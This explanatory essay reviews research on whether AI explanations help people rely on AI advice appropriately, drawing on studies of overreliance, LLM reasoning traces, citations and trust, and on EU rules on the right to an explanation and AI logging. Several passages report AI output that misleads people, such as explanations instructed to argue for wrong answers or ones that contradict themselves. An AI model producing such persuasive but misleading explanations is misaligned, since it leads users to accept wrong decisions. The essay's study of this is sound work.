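By 2020, many studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51.1 percent accuracy on their own and 74.6 percent with an AI that explained its advice, but the AI alone reached 87.0 percent. In a study of loan defaults, on a scale where unaided people score 0 and the AI scores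 1, people with the AI scored 0.68. When the AI is this much more accurate, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their scores, as in the top row of the table above.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a written argument for the LSAT questions.

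On every task, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Researchers call this complementary performance, and it is the usual reason for keeping a person involved. Adding explanations did not significantly improve the results. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

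The researchers also tried explaining the AI's two most likely answers, so that people would see the case against its advice. In a pilot study with beer reviews, this made people somewhat less likely to follow wrong advice but didn't improve their overall accuracy. A version that showed the case for the second answer only when the AI was unsure didn't improve overall accuracy either.

When Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the LSAT results, they found that people relied on the AI somewhat too much overall, but that this hurt their performance very little. Following the AI on the wrong questions hurt it far more. Warning people to trust the AI less would not have helped them identify those questions.

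### Making people think

Another possibility is that people barely read explanations. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are interface designs that push people to think for themselves, for example by making them wait before seeing the AI's explanation. These designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most.

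Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that these designs also made people follow correct advice less often. To reverse the earlier arithmetic, suppose people go from accepting 85 percent of all advice, right or wrong, to accepting 70 percent. They follow less wrong advice, but with a model that is right 80 percent of the time, their accuracy drops from 71 to 62 percent. A fall in overreliance is therefore no better evidence of good judgment than a rise in accuracy. Researchers have to report separately how people responded to correct advice and to wrong advice.

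Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a lender that chose software by asking its officers which version they preferred might well choose the least helpful one.

### Explanations with nothing in them

Social psychologists have found that people comply with a request more readily when it comes with a reason, even one that conveys no information. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this idea with a prototype program that recommends food, in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people in a laboratory received either no explanation, a real one or an empty one. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones.

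With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the two kinds of explanation. Other experiments show that poor explanations can also lower people's trust in a model. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people used an image classifier whose explanations either made sense to a human or didn't. Those who saw the weaker explanations underestimated the classifier's accuracy, although they had watched it work. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, participants guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none, and participants tended to go with their own intuitions.

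These findings may differ because an empty sentence gives readers nothing to disagree with, unlike a highlighted patch of background or a dubious claim about a song. But rejecting a system because its explanations look odd isn't good judgment either. Nourani and colleagues' participants ended up judging the classifier less accurately, and loan officers could similarly lose confidence in a model that relied on unfamiliar but sound patterns.

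### Averages over many experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of experiments from 27 articles. In these experiments, people chose between options, and researchers could score each choice as right or wrong. The comparison between AI advice with explanations and AI advice alone covers about 7,700 participants.

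Haag reports effects as standardized mean differences because the tasks differed in difficulty. A standardized mean difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 percentage points. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who received explanations would outscore a random person who didn't about 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if explanations had no effect.

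| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanations, against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| The same, feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
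| The same, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Most of the benefit in the top row must come from the AI's advice, since explanations add so little to it. Even the 0.09 may be too high, because studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger effects. A study has a higher risk of bias if, for example, it doesn't describe how researchers assigned people to groups, or leaves many participants out of the analysis. Among the most careful studies, the effect is small enough to be due to chance. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure falls to 0.07, just short of statistical significance. The differences between kinds of explanation could also be due to chance.

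Explanations can matter in particular settings even if their average effect is near zero. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found a similar average of 0.07 in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which covered only nine articles. They estimated that the true effect in a new setting would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74, so a lender adding explanations to its software could expect anything from considerable harm to considerable benefit. Effects varied less in Haag's larger collection, and most of the variation came from five unusual results.

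Both meta-analyses measure accuracy, so the earlier arithmetic applies. A small average gain could come entirely from people accepting more advice from systems that were usually right. To rule this out, the studies would have to report acceptance of correct and incorrect advice separately.

### Trust and calibration

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. They call the correlation moderate in their abstract, but on the scale in their paper, correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 are weak. A correlation of 0.2 means differences in explainability account for about 4 percent of the variation in trust.

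Even a strong correlation between explainability and trust would not show that explanations make trust more accurate. Suppose a lender has two models, one right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, and officers trust both equally. If explanations raise trust in both models by the same amount, explainability and trust will be correlated, but the officers still won't be able to tell which model deserves more trust, and they may now trust the worse one too much. To measure whether trust is well placed, researchers would have to compare it with each system's accuracy. Most of the studies that Atf and Lewis combined measured trust by questionnaire.

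An experiment that measured both trust and behavior suggests that explanations can undermine their own purpose. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. An AI advised them, and about half also saw SHAP attributions for its advice. The AI was about 98 percent accurate in testing, so the researchers altered some of the data to cause it to make clear errors.

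People who saw attributions found the AI more transparent, but they also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. Other things being equal, people who found the AI more transparent were less likely to abandon a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. Those who thought it more competent or held it more responsible were more likely to do so. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people let the AI correct their own mistakes. Only the attributions were assigned at random, so the links between people's attitudes and their choices are correlations and may have other causes. For a loan officer, for example, a clear list of reasons might make a bad reason easier to spot but also make the decision feel like the model's responsibility.

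### Answer first, explanation later

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the same people's answers before and after they saw an explanation, whereas most experiments compare one group that sees only the AI's answer with another that also sees an explanation. Twenty-seven participants solved up to 16 visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and then its explanation, and could change their own answer after each. The explanation was either text written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the AI's answer. Participants also saw a notice that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time.

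| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but not more confident. Adding the explanation produced a small but statistically significant rise in confidence, with no gain in accuracy. The explanation's effect did not differ significantly between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, though 27 people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

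These participants relied on the AI too little, even though they were paid for correct answers. If the AI really was right three times in four, they would have scored far higher than 49.8 percent by copying it every time. The more confident people were in their own first answer, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's. Encouraging them to accept more advice would have helped them, which is another reason to think that no single level of trust suits every system.

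In a follow-up with 100 people and ten puzzles, Cohen and colleagues fixed the AI's accuracy at 60 percent. People alone got 24.6 percent right, and those with the AI got between 53.5 and 60.5 percent. Adding a heatmap, a written explanation or the AI's estimated probability for each answer made no significant difference. But explanations written by a language model raised accuracy on LSAT questions, so the effect of explanations also depends on the task.

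### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's advice. Suppose an AI gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that confirms it. The reader can quickly check the answer. But if the AI labels a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still can't tell whether the label is right, because the reviewer may call the film terrible at the end.

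They compare the helpful cases to a class of problems in computer science that seem to take an enormous amount of time to solve, but whose solutions are quick to check. Similarly, finding a way through a large maze may take a long time, but anyone can follow a drawn path and see whether it crosses a wall. If the AI searches and the person checks, together they can do better than either alone, even if the AI is often wrong.

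Fok and Weld judge that explanations let people verify the AI's answers in five of 29 tasks from earlier studies, including trivia questions and mazes. In all five, people and AI together outperformed either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened without explanations. The pattern fits their theory well, but they classified the explanations after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

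Fok and Weld's theory explains why seeing the apartment formula didn't help. A person can follow every step of the calculation and still not know what the apartment will sell for. The theory also explains why an explanation can help without being faithful. Suppose an AI solves a maze by some unknown method and a separate program then draws the path. The drawing doesn't show how the AI found its answer, but people can still use it to check that answer. Fok and Weld limit this claim to single decisions. They accept that developers and auditors may need faithful explanations, and that such explanations may teach users about an AI's abilities over time.

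An explanation can also help by showing that the AI's reason is absurd. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious. Fok and Weld argue that this rarely works in practice, because an AI often gives wrong advice for reasons that look sensible and sometimes gives correct advice for reasons that look wrong. In the second case, a person may reject the correct answer because of the reason given, and if they don't, they still have to solve the problem from scratch.

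### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain overreliance in terms of effort. A person can solve the problem alone, check the AI's advice or accept it unchecked. Accepting it takes no effort but risks an error. In their account, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking the advice much easier than solving the problem alone. Explanations in many earlier studies didn't do this, because reading them took about as much work as doing the task.

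Five experiments with 731 people tested this using mazes with four possible exits. The AI named an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Sometimes it also highlighted a path as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, people shown highlighted paths followed wrong advice about as often as people without them. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which were hard to solve alone, the paths reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. When written directions such as "left, up, right" replaced the highlighted path, overreliance was as high as with no explanation. The directions contained the same information, but following them through the maze took far more effort.

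The researchers then made errors as easy to see as they could by coloring the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw these paths followed any wrong advice. The group is small, but the result suggests people don't follow an AI when they can see it is wrong.

People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. Someone who expects the AI to be wrong one time in five gains at most 10 cents a maze from checking at the higher rate, but only a fifth of a cent at the lower. Accepting the advice unchecked is therefore reasonable at the lower rate, and low pay may explain some of the overreliance in online experiments. A loan officer making real decisions might check more carefully, but might not with a quota of 80 applications a day.

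The account based on effort adds to Fok and Weld's by explaining why few people will use written directions to verify an exit, even though the directions make this possible. Fok and Weld agree that verification is a matter of degree and that the effort it takes matters. They suggest a variation of the task in which people must find the exit with the shortest path. Showing only the path to the AI's chosen exit would then help little, because people would also need to see the paths to the other exits.

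The maze experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the researchers built the explanations so that every error was visible, for example as a path through a wall. When a real credit model is wrong about an applicant, its attributions look much like those for a correct score.

### What a loan officer can check

The officer can easily verify some of what went into the woman's score. If the attributions show that an old default raised her score, the officer can open the credit file and see whether the default is hers. The explanation saves effort because the officer knows which of 17 inputs to check first. This works only if the attribution is faithful. If the model relied on a mistyped income but the attribution pointed to the default, the officer would check the wrong document.

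Nobody can verify in advance the prediction itself, that a person will default over the coming years, and two people with identical files may turn out differently. For such judgments, the officer can do little better than follow the model if it has the better record with similar applicants, and their own judgment if they do. Fok and Weld compare this to photographers who let a camera set the exposure automatically but override it in snow, where they know it goes wrong. A lender could likewise tell its officers that the model has often misjudged self-employed borrowers, and they could check those applications more carefully without any explanation of the individual score.

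The lender can compile that record only from loans it made. If it refuses the woman, it will never find out whether she would have repaid, so neither the officer nor the model can learn from a mistaken refusal.

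## Do explanations written by language models make users' trust more accurate?

In October, the loan officer who signed off on the woman's refusal had a page of fluent argument to read instead of a score with some attributions. The agent that made the decision also wrote the argument, so if it had misread a payslip, the page would probably contain the same mistake, stated just as confidently. Officers at lenders that rent a closed model would usually see only a summary of its reasoning.

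Readers easily take a language model's explanation for an account of how it reached its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to think aloud while they used ChatGPT to answer questions. Nine took the supporting details in its replies as a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached the answer, often because a reply went step by step or cited sources. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected that idea.

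### An experiment with exam problems

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how different kinds of text affect people who can't check an answer themselves. The participants were high-school graduates, who each got eight problems from JEE Advanced, a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly and four wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Everyone got the same four problems, plus four chosen at random from a larger set.

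The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only R1's answer. Each of the other four groups saw the answer with either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace by GPT-4o-mini, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments from the problem and R1's answer, without seeing the trace.

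| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues found that people who read reasoning traces accepted many more correct answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly as many wrong ones. Traces that persuaded without informing would have raised acceptance of both. Summaries raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, as two-sided arguments did, though by smaller amounts. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments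 helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones.

The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. That share was 47.3 percent for people who saw only the answer and between 40.9 and 43.9 percent in the other four groups, so by this measure every kind of explanation lowered false trust.

### Separating persuasion from discernment

The index in the last column comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. The theory assumes that every answer gives a reader some impression of being right, that correct answers make a stronger impression on average, and that the reader accepts any answer whose impression passes a personal threshold. Suppose the impressions from correct answers follow one bell curve and those from wrong answers follow another with the same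 spread. The index, *d′*, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

*d′* = *z*(share of correct answers accepted) − *z*(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0. For traces, 75 percent becomes 0.67 and 54 percent becomes 0.10, and the difference between them is the index, 0.57. At an index of 0, people can't tell correct answers from wrong ones at all. Someone who doesn't lean towards yes or no would judge 53 percent of answers correctly at an index of 0.16, 61 percent at 0.57 and 84 percent at 2.

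By this measure, traces helped people about as much as two-sided arguments did. But trace readers accepted 64.5 percent of all answers, compared with 57.3 percent in both the two-sided group and the answer-only group. Traces therefore seem to have informed people but also lowered their threshold for accepting an answer, and for wrong answers the two effects canceled out. People who read two-sided arguments accepted no more answers than the answer-only group, but they were better at telling which ones were right.

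People who read the AI's reasoning trace and people who read two-sided arguments judged the same share of answers correctly, 60.4 percent. Which text is better depends on how often the AI is right and on how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Two-sided arguments would suit a lender that mainly wants to avoid accepting the agent's bad decisions. If the AI were right 90 percent of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers as often as they did in the study, trace readers would judge 72 percent of answers correctly and readers of two-sided arguments 66 percent, but someone who accepted every answer would judge 90 percent correctly.

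Each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgments, four from each person, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points. Two-sided arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only seven judgments out of 96. The gap between the indexes for traces and for answers alone has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9, and even that interval assumes the judgments were independent, which they weren't. The experiment therefore can't establish that traces help people, or that two-sided arguments help them more. But its best estimate is that traces do help, so it doesn't support the claim that they don't inform.

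### The explanations that felt most helpful

After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 percent of the one-sided arguments, 72.4 percent of the two-sided ones, 64.0 percent of the summaries and 56.5 percent of the traces. This ranking is nearly the reverse of how much participants could learn about that process from each text. Only the trace came before the answer and could have influenced it. DeepSeek-V3 was instructed to write one-sided arguments explaining why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. Those arguments also didn't lead to the most accurate judgments, just as the favorite format in Lim and colleagues' experiment wasn't the best for finding errors.

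When people found a trace helpful, they nearly always accepted the answer. The published percentages correspond to 51 cases in which people called the trace for a wrong answer helpful, and they accepted the answer in 43 of them. When they called the trace unhelpful, they accepted 11 of 49 wrong answers, but also only 20 of 38 correct ones. Participants gave this rating after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they already agreed with the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly reports that people's trust in a model's reasoning mostly followed their agreement with its verdict, even when the reasoning was flawed.

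### Longer explanations and stated doubt

A language model's internal probabilities contain some information about which of its answers are doubtful, but its ordinary explanations convey little of it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read explanations by three older models, including GPT-3.5, and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. They calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; random guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6.

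A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest versions were a single sentence with no reasons, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which answers were right. They scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, a difference that could be due to chance.

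People responded sensibly to stated doubt and were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two matched, so nobody used such a system. In this simulation, people's confidence tracked correctness more closely than with the usual explanations.

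Their answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. Most participants didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's rejected answers were right 39 percent of the time. A loan officer who learns that the agent is unsure has better options, such as asking the applicant for another document or passing the file to a colleague. But the lender would first have to check that the agent's stated doubt matches how often it is wrong.

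### Sources and contradictions

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, along with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The questions had surprising answers, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had got them right. Each of Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The last column of the table averages people's accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

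| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | People's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The rise was larger for right answers, as with Palod and colleagues' traces, but Kim and colleagues don't report that difference as statistically significant. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that drop. People also said they would ask a follow-up question far less often when they had an explanation, whether or not the answer was right.

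Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that gap may exist because more careful people clicked. The links were real and mostly accurate, so a wrong answer often conflicted with its own sources. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected an answer for that reason. Sources that don't support the answer could have the opposite effect, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust even when their support was weak.

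Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 percent of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent when it didn't. The contradictions were accidental and involved only three questions, so something else about those questions could explain the difference. None of the correct answers had a contradictory explanation, so it is unclear whether contradictions would also lead people to reject correct answers.

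Showing evidence in more detail may change how much people trust a model without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that let 26 people compare a model's answer with research papers claim by claim. Participants trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly.

### Doctors and citations

Experts might use sources better. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians on 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer of a system called CORA, which searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. No physician saw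 CORA's answers without the citations, so the citations may have contributed little or nothing to the rise.

The physicians' ratings were closely related to whether they then changed their answers. When a physician was initially wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched in 77 percent of cases after judging at least one passage supportive, and in 34 percent otherwise. When the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases after judging a passage supportive, and in 2 of 25 otherwise.

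These physicians had reason to trust an answer more when it appeared to have support, because CORA was right on 93 percent of the questions where most raters found a supportive passage and on 66 percent of the rest. Following such answers fails in the few cases where a passage is about the right disease or drug but doesn't establish the answer. Chanda and colleagues note that the numbers are small and that they did not vary the quality of the citations. Physicians already convinced by CORA's answer may also have rated its passages more generously.

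*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

### Programmers and incomplete explanations

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers, two thirds of them professionals, to judge whether assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were correct. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's output is correct. Participants recognized 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident either way.

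One function returned the numbers two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion for it failed if either list contained the same number twice. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw that assertion noticed the problem, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct version approved it.

Most of the assertions came with a written explanation, which was exact, too strict, incomplete or wrong. Even exact explanations didn't significantly improve the programmers' judgments. An exact explanation of a faulty assertion describes what the code checks, but the reader still has to notice that the code should check something else. Programmers who read incomplete explanations judged 54.3 percent of assertions correctly, compared with 62.7 percent for those who read none. They did significantly worse than programmers who read exact explanations, yet they were more confident than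 those who read none (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale up to 5). Years of experience made no measurable difference.

A reasoning summary also leaves out parts of the full trace. If it omits the step where the agent went wrong, an officer may feel better informed but be less able to find the mistake. Palod and colleagues' summaries did not have this effect on average, but they performed worst among people who thought they might be able to solve the problem with more time. Those readers judged 51.8 percent of answers correctly with a summary and 61.7 percent with the full trace.

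In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 developers trusted an AI code reviewer most when it gave detailed explanations, but they agreed with it most often, 89 percent of the time, when it gave only brief feedback. The detailed explanations may have given them more to question.

### Arguments against the answer

Two-sided arguments are meant to give people a reason to doubt an answer they would otherwise accept, but the arguments against it needn't identify a real flaw. For example, DeepSeek-V3 argued against R1's correct solution to an integral by listing mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. An officer who read a similar list for every application would soon start skipping it.

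A related method shows people a model's two most likely answers with an explanation of each. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using the questions GPT-5-mini was least confident about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's own 37.7 percent. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance, so showing a second answer did little to help people catch the model's errors.

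In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) matched the explanation to the user's current trust. Laypeople each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from written symptoms, with advice from a simulated AI. After every problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Without explanations, doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise.

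The researchers then showed some participants an argument for the AI's advice, but only when their trust was below 5. In those cases, participants rejected correct advice 13 to 31 percent less often, and the accuracy of their final decisions rose by 10 to 19 percent, depending on the task. Other participants saw reasons the advice might be wrong, but only when their trust was above 8. In those cases, they accepted wrong advice 10 to 23 percent less often, and accuracy rose by 8 to 20 percent. Always showing either kind of explanation worked less well, and doctors who always saw supporting arguments made worse decisions than doctors who saw none.

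Part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. Participants had to wait 15 seconds before acting on advice that came with a supporting argument, and in a separate test a 10-second pause with no explanation also reduced overreliance among people with high trust. The method also requires knowing how much a person trusts the system, which the researchers couldn't reliably infer from behavior. Unlike the participants, loan officers don't learn the right answer after each decision, so their trust could stay too high or too low for years.

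*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the lender's March system. A conventional model predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, and GPT-4 wrote a comment on how each fact in the profile might have led to the prediction. GPT-4 had no access to the model's workings, so its comments were plausible guesses. Showing people all of the comments, or a series of them one at a time, didn't significantly improve their decisions. The researchers then built a program that learned from earlier participants' reactions which comments tended to lead to good decisions, and showed only those. People who saw the selected comments made more accurate decisions and followed wrong advice less often.

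### What a lender could show its officers

Of these remedies, sources have the best support. Kim and colleagues assigned them at random, and people who saw them responded better to both right and wrong answers. The October agent could link each factual claim on its page to the line of the payslip or credit file it came from, which would speed up the officer's checks. But a link can't show that an old default justifies a refusal, and the physicians' mistakes suggest that officers may accept a bad conclusion because the facts behind it are true.

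Software could also compare the agent's page with the file and highlight contradictions, as Kim and colleagues suggest, but the evidence for that comes from three trivia questions. Two-sided arguments have shown promise mainly when people see them selectively, and stated doubt has so far improved people's confidence more than their decisions. A lender could test what works for its own officers by mixing applications with known errors into their queue and giving different groups different kinds of explanation. It could then count how many errors each group catches and how many sound decisions it overturns.

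## What explanation does the law require, and is a record enough?

An American lender has to give the woman specific reasons for each refusal, or tell her that she can ask for them. If she lived in the European Union, she could ask the lender how its system had used her data. From December 2027, lenders there will also have to keep logs of what such systems do. The duties to keep records and to explain serve different people, and a lender can meet one without meeting the other.

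### The right to an explanation in EU privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One of its examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Under Article 22, a company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. People can usually give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

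The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its introductory text, which isn't binding. Lawyers therefore disagreed about whether a right to explanation existed, though opinion gradually moved in favor of one, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal.

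An Austrian court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it produced with the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's score, so that she could check all this.

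The CJEU instead held that the customer had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't use either to contest a decision. The company had to make clear to her which of her data it had used, however complex the system was. It also had to explain why the real assessment differed from the one it had sent her.

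By this standard, the lender couldn't answer the woman by printing its March model or sending her the October agent's full log. The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The lender could produce one by rerunning the application, and might tell her that it would have approved $11,000. That alone probably wouldn't be enough, because she still wouldn't know which other facts the model used.

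### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that a country can't decide in advance that secrecy outweighs access. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

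This procedure partly resolves the Austrian court's concern that a company could send a false explanation and nobody outside would know. A judge with access to the formula can compare it with the explanation. The judge would learn much less from an agent's log, because it records only a single run, and might have to order the lender to rerun the decision.

### When a person signs off

The March refusal would count as automated if the lender applied its cut-off without anyone reviewing the file. In October a loan officer signed off, so the lender could argue that a person made the decision, but this is weak if the officer approved whatever the agent wrote. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the CJEU held that a score can be the automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it, as a commentary on Mondaq explains. SCHUFA supplied its scores to other companies,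 so the ruling doesn't directly cover an officer and an agent at the same lender, but a court could extend its reasoning to them.

### Logging and explaining in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own scoring model is both.

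| Article | What it requires | Who must do it | Who uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | A system that records events automatically | Provider | Provider, deployer and authorities |
| 19 | Keeping the logs under the provider's control | Provider | Provider and authorities |
| 26 | Human oversight, and keeping logs for at least six months | Deployer | Deployer and authorities |
| 13 | Output that the deployer can interpret, with instructions | Provider | Deployer |
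| 14 | A design that people can oversee and override | Provider | Loan officers |
| 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Deployer | The person affected |

Article 12, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, lists three purposes for logs: identifying risks and major changes to the system, monitoring it after release, and letting the deployer watch how it operates. It does not list informing the people the system makes decisions about. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, but the logs stay with the companies and the authorities.

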